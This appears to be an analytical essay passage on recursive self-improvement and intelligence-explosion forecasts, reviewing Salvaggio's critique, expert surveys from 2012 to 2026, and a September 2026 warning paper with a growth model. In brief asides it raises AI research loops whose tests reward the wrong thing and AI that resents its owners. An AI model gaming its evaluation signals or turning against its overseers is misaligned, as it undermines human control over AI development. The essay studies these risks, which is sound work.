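In *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, the writer Eryk Salvaggio (2026) asks the more basic question of what the "self" is supposed to be. He argues that improvement loops depend on replacing some human judgement with an automatic signal, such as a test that code either passes or fails. A model can improve at whatever the signal rewards, but something has to produce the signal and change it when it stops being useful. Salvaggio doubts that current models can do this well for every part of their own development. He compares a closed loop to a microphone placed too near its speaker, which amplifies its own sound until only a howl is left. Many copies of one model might similarly converge on the same ideas.

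He cites an experiment from the summer of 2026 in which agents received research questions from unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents had to design a study, carry it out and interpret the results, and the papers' authors graded their work. The agents could handle the engineering but did badly at the rest, and often continued with an approach that had clearly failed. *TasteVal* gave models a narrower problem and a stream of experimental results to respond to, which may be why they did so much better there.

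Anthropic had already answered much of this. It argued that brilliant new ideas are rare in AI research, and that most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks, fixing it and trying again. Claude is already good at that kind of work. Even if Claude never learned to choose problems well, people who spent nearly all their time setting the direction could each steer far more research than before. Anthropic also suspects that models will acquire judgement after failing at it for a time, as they did with explaining jokes.

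The microphone comparison is also an imperfect fit for research. When an agent trains a model and tests it, the result is new information from outside the agent, which can be unexpected and can show that the idea was wrong. A loop that includes experiments is not closed in Salvaggio's sense, though it can still go astray if the tests reward the wrong thing.

The term "recursive self-improvement" makes the process sound more like introspection than it is. The "self" that improves is at present a laboratory, whose people, models and chips together produce a new model, which then joins in the work. No model has to recognise the next one as a version of itself, and Anthropic's engineers could just as well use another company's model to help build Claude.

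The agents in the NeurIPS experiment failed partly because they didn't notice that they were stuck, so better metacognition, a form of self-awareness, could still plausibly speed up AI research.

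## Expert surveys and statements since 2010

Surveys can show whether the people who build AI expect an intelligence explosion and whether they connect it with self-awareness, but not whether one will happen. The 2008 IEEE questionnaire covered both subjects and went to a few prominent people. Later surveys included far more researchers but covered the two subjects separately.

### From human level to superintelligence

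*Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports the results of a short questionnaire that the philosopher Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom sent to 549 people in 2012 and 2013. They avoided terms such as "singularity" that might put people off. They asked respondents to assume that a machine could one day "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human", and to estimate how likely it was that machine intelligence would greatly surpass every human in most professions within two years after that, and within thirty.

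The median answers were 10 percent for two years and 75 percent for thirty. The 10 percent includes every faster scenario, such as Wright's few hours. The 75 percent does not show that respondents expected an intelligence explosion, because thirty years of ordinary human research might also produce superintelligence.

Only 170 people replied, and their answers depended heavily on where Müller and Bostrom had found them:

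| Group | Replies | Median chance within 2 years | Median chance within 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attendees of conferences on artificial general intelligence | 72 of 111 | 15% | 90% |
| Attendees of a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 | 10% | 60% |
| Members of the Greek AI association | 26 of 250 | 5% | 55% |
| The 100 most cited AI authors | 29 of 100 | 5% | 50% |

People already working towards general AI were the most likely to reply and the most confident, and gave more than 40% of the answers. The most cited authors put the chance of superintelligence within thirty years at about 50%.

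The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a critic of AI since the 1960s, refused to take part and called the questionnaire biased and "a waste of time". Müller and Bostrom worried that other sceptics had stayed away too, so they pressed 28 people who had not replied, and three then answered. These three did not generally predict later dates for human-level AI than the other respondents did, but three answers are too few to draw much from.

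### Is the argument broadly correct?

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, asked more directly about the intelligence explosion in its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*. It wrote to 18,459 researchers who had published in six leading AI venues, and 2,778 (15 percent) replied. About 300 of them read a short argument that if AI systems do nearly all research and development, their improvements will speed up technological progress, including progress in AI, and that this loop could make progress more than ten times faster in less than five years. AI Impacts then asked them, "How likely do you find this argument to be broadly correct?"

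| Answer | Share of 299 respondents |
|---|---|
| Quite likely (81–100%) | 9% |
| Likely (61–80%) | 20% |
| About even chance (41–60%) | 24% |
| Unlikely (21–40%) | 24% |
| Quite unlikely (0–20%) | 23% |

The median respondent chose "about even chance", as in AI Impacts' survey the year before. This is far from a consensus, but the 2009 AAAI panel had been sceptical overall, whereas by 2023 more than half of the respondents gave the idea at least roughly even odds. The wording probably made it easier to agree. The argument starts with AI already doing nearly all the research and includes only effects that the loop "could" cause, so someone who expected neither that starting point nor those effects could still agree with it.

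Other respondents were asked to assume that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people. Their median estimate of the chance of machines "vastly better than humans at all professions" was 10 percent within two years and 60 percent within thirty. The two-year figure matches the one from Müller and Bostrom's survey a decade earlier.

Small differences between such numbers mean little, because a question's wording can shift them by decades. In the 2023 survey reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Grace, Stewart and colleagues asked some researchers when machines would outperform people at every task and others when machines would be able to do every occupation. The two sound like nearly the same achievement, but the forecasts reached even odds in 2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations.

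No intelligence explosion has happened, so nobody has a track record of predicting one. But people who know the field well have made large errors about its speed. In 2023, some of the same researchers forecast a 50% chance that AI would be able to prove theorems fit for top mathematics journals within about 22 years. By 2026, according to Patel, AI systems were better at mathematics than the best people. Yudkowsky made the opposite error in his early forecasts, expecting superhuman AI too soon.

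### Interviews and panels in 2025 and 2026

For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025, out of 182 invited. They defined an intelligence explosion as AI developing better AI, faster each time, until the process no longer needs people. Twenty of the 25 named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Only two clearly rejected the idea that AI could improve itself recursively, though technical doubts about explosive growth came up in 16 of the interviews.

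Researchers at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path to automated AI research, while academics more often saw major obstacles. One PhD student doubted that language models could come up with ideas that change a field, partly because even experts can't tell in advance which ideas will do so. Someone who had worked at a leading company said that people there had repeatedly seen confident objections turn out to be false.

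Each side also had an explanation for the other's opinion. Academics pointed out that companies have investors to impress. Company researchers thought that universities punish this kind of speculation, and one academic agreed that raising it risks being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". If both are right, the two groups disagree partly for reasons unrelated to the evidence. The sample can't show how common either view is, since Field and colleagues found ten of the 25 participants through recommendations and professional contacts.

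One company researcher thought that self-improvement needs a "bootstrapping level", and offered a test for it that involves something like self-awareness: "Can the model evaluate its own answers?" Models had only recently become able to do so. This is metacognition, and it resembles Minsky's condition that a program must recognise an improvement when it finds one. The researcher treated it as one of several thresholds of ability, not as a machine becoming conscious.

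Larger panels also have problems with wording. The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel had to choose between slow, moderate and rapid progress by the end of 2030. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* objects that someone who expects something unlike all three has to pick the nearest, which makes the answer hard to interpret.

Individual forecasters can be much bolder. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) cites a November 2026 update from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, titled *Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All*. This is one group's judgement and is weak evidence of what researchers in general believe.

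### When AI might have experiences

*Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 582 AI researchers and 825 American adults in May 2024. It defined subjective experience as perceiving things and having feelings, such as pain, from a first-person viewpoint, which is close to phenomenal consciousness. Only 6.2 percent of the researchers who received the invitation took part, but the invitation didn't reveal the topic, so interest in machine consciousness can't have determined who opened the survey.

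The median researcher put the chance that some AI system already had experiences at 1 percent, rising to 25 percent by 2034 and 70 percent by 2100. The median estimate of the chance that no AI system ever would was 10 percent, but the mean was 29 percent because some researchers thought this very likely. Dreksler and colleagues say that philosophers and other specialists gave broadly similar answers in earlier surveys, judging such experiences unlikely now but possible later. AI researchers have no special expertise in consciousness, and Dreksler and colleagues would like philosophers of mind and neuroscientists to be surveyed for comparison.

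When asked for a year instead of a probability, the median researcher gave a 50% chance of AI with experiences by 2050. This is close to the AI Impacts survey's estimate of 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, and both surveys drew on the same list of authors. The similar dates might suggest that researchers expect awareness and superhuman ability to arrive together.

Another explanation is that people may just say "in about 25 years" about something they think possible but can't yet see how to build. Müller and Bostrom remark that predictions about AI tend to cluster around 25 years ahead, regardless of when they are made. Their own respondents gave even odds of human-level AI by 2040, about 27 years away. The AI Impacts date was 24 years away, and the date for experiences was 26.

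A better guide is a question about which tasks an AI could do as well as a skilled human only if it had experiences:

| Task | Researchers: needs experience | Researchers: does not | Public: needs experience | Public: does not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accumulate vast wealth | 10% | 86% | 20% | 75% |
| Develop a scientific theory | 25% | 70% | 31% | 63% |
| Act as a fair judge | 33% | 61% | 61% | 33% |
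| Serve as a therapist | 43% | 52% | 68% | 26% |

Developing a scientific theory is the closest of these to AI research, and 70 percent of the AI researchers thought a machine could do it without experiencing anything. Most of them therefore seem to treat gaining experience and gaining the ability to do such work as separate events. The quarter who disagreed were saying that the work requires experience, much as global workspace theory might imply, but they weren't saying that a machine that gained experience would start to improve itself.

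No survey appears to have asked directly whether self-awareness would cause runaway improvement, or whether runaway improvement would cause self-awareness. Dreksler and colleagues come closest, but they list perceptions of self-awareness among the subjects that still need study. They found that 46 percent of AI researchers and 59 percent of the public thought AI systems with subjective experience would be more dangerous to humanity than those without. Some respondents may have assumed that a self-aware machine would quickly become superintelligent, but others could have expected danger for a different reason, such as a machine resenting its owners.

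### The warning of September 2026

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), published on 28 September 2026, treats this as possible. The 22 researchers who wrote it include neural network pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark, and Eric Horvitz, who had set up the sceptical AAAI panel.

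They describe the automation of AI research as the trigger, which would start the same feedback loop that Forethought had modelled. Machine self-awareness plays no part in this process. One reason they give for expecting AI research to be automated early is that AI companies know their own work so well.

Much of their evidence comes from those companies. Anthropic reported that AI completed 26 percent of its research and development work with only high-level human supervision in August 2026, up from 1 percent in March. Chan and colleagues also cite an automated system that wrote a paper that passed peer review at a conference workshop. In 2023 the AI Impacts respondents expected it to take 19 years for AI to have a 50 percent chance of researching and writing a high-quality machine-learning paper. Workshops have lower standards, so the workshop paper doesn't quite refute that forecast, but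 it came much sooner than the forecast would suggest.

The paper's most quoted figure is that a year of progress at today's pace might eventually take five weeks. It comes from a model in which

*growth rate of A = E*<sup>λ</sup> / *A*<sup>β</sup>

where *A* is the quality of AI software, *E* is research effort, λ measures how much extra effort helps and β how quickly ideas get harder to find. Constants are left out. Once AI does all the research, *E* grows in proportion to *A*, and the returns to research, *r*, equal λ/β. Averaging published estimates for three fields gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. Each doubling of *A* then takes 76 percent as long as the one before. If the first takes four and a half months, progress is ten times faster after about 17 months.

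The estimate of λ looks too high. It implies that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast, although Chan and colleagues warn that extra researchers may duplicate one another's work. If λ were 1 and *r* stayed the same, reaching the tenfold speed would take about 23 months. The uncertainty in *r* is more serious, because in two of the three fields the range of plausible values extends below 1, where progress would slow down.

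Chan and colleagues call the evidence preliminary and sometimes mixed, and accept that shortages of compute or data, tasks that resist automation and long training runs could each hinder an intelligence explosion. They also say that AI has not yet raised productivity enough to set one off. Some of this caution disappeared in the news coverage. Olson (2026), in *AI pioneers warn of an "intelligence explosion"*, first reported them as saying that self-improving models "will" create an explosion, and only later that they thought it far from certain.

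Sceptics can accept most of the paper's facts and still doubt its conclusion. Naam objects that the loop is currently several times too weak to sustain itself. Chan and colleagues agree that it has not reached the threshold, but they differ with him over how fast the gap is closing. The following month, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up. Its report, which was not a reply to the paper, gives sceptics a better argument than any survey does because it concerns what has happened in a laboratory that already relies heavily on AI.

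Some of the authors work for companies that would profit from a belief in fast progress. Stan (2026), in *"The window for action may close"*, reports that they wrote in a personal capacity, and that Dawn Song, listed in the paper under the University of California, Berkeley, is also a vice president at Meta. But the authors ask governments to consider compulsory reporting, outside audits and limits on how much AI capabilities may increase in a given period, and a company has little obvious reason to want those for itself. Davidson and Eth are also among the authors, and their earlier work supplied part of the case for a software explosion, so their signatures don't add independent support for it.

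A few days after publication, Hinton wrote on X that the idea of an intelligence explosion was old, but that many leading researchers had only recently come to believe it could happen soon (Dong Jing, 2026, *"AI教父"Hinton首篇RSI论文*, on the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn). He may well be right about the researchers he knows, but the AI Impacts surveys can't confirm it, because the median answer didn't change between 2022 and 2023, and the coding agents that changed how laboratories work came later.
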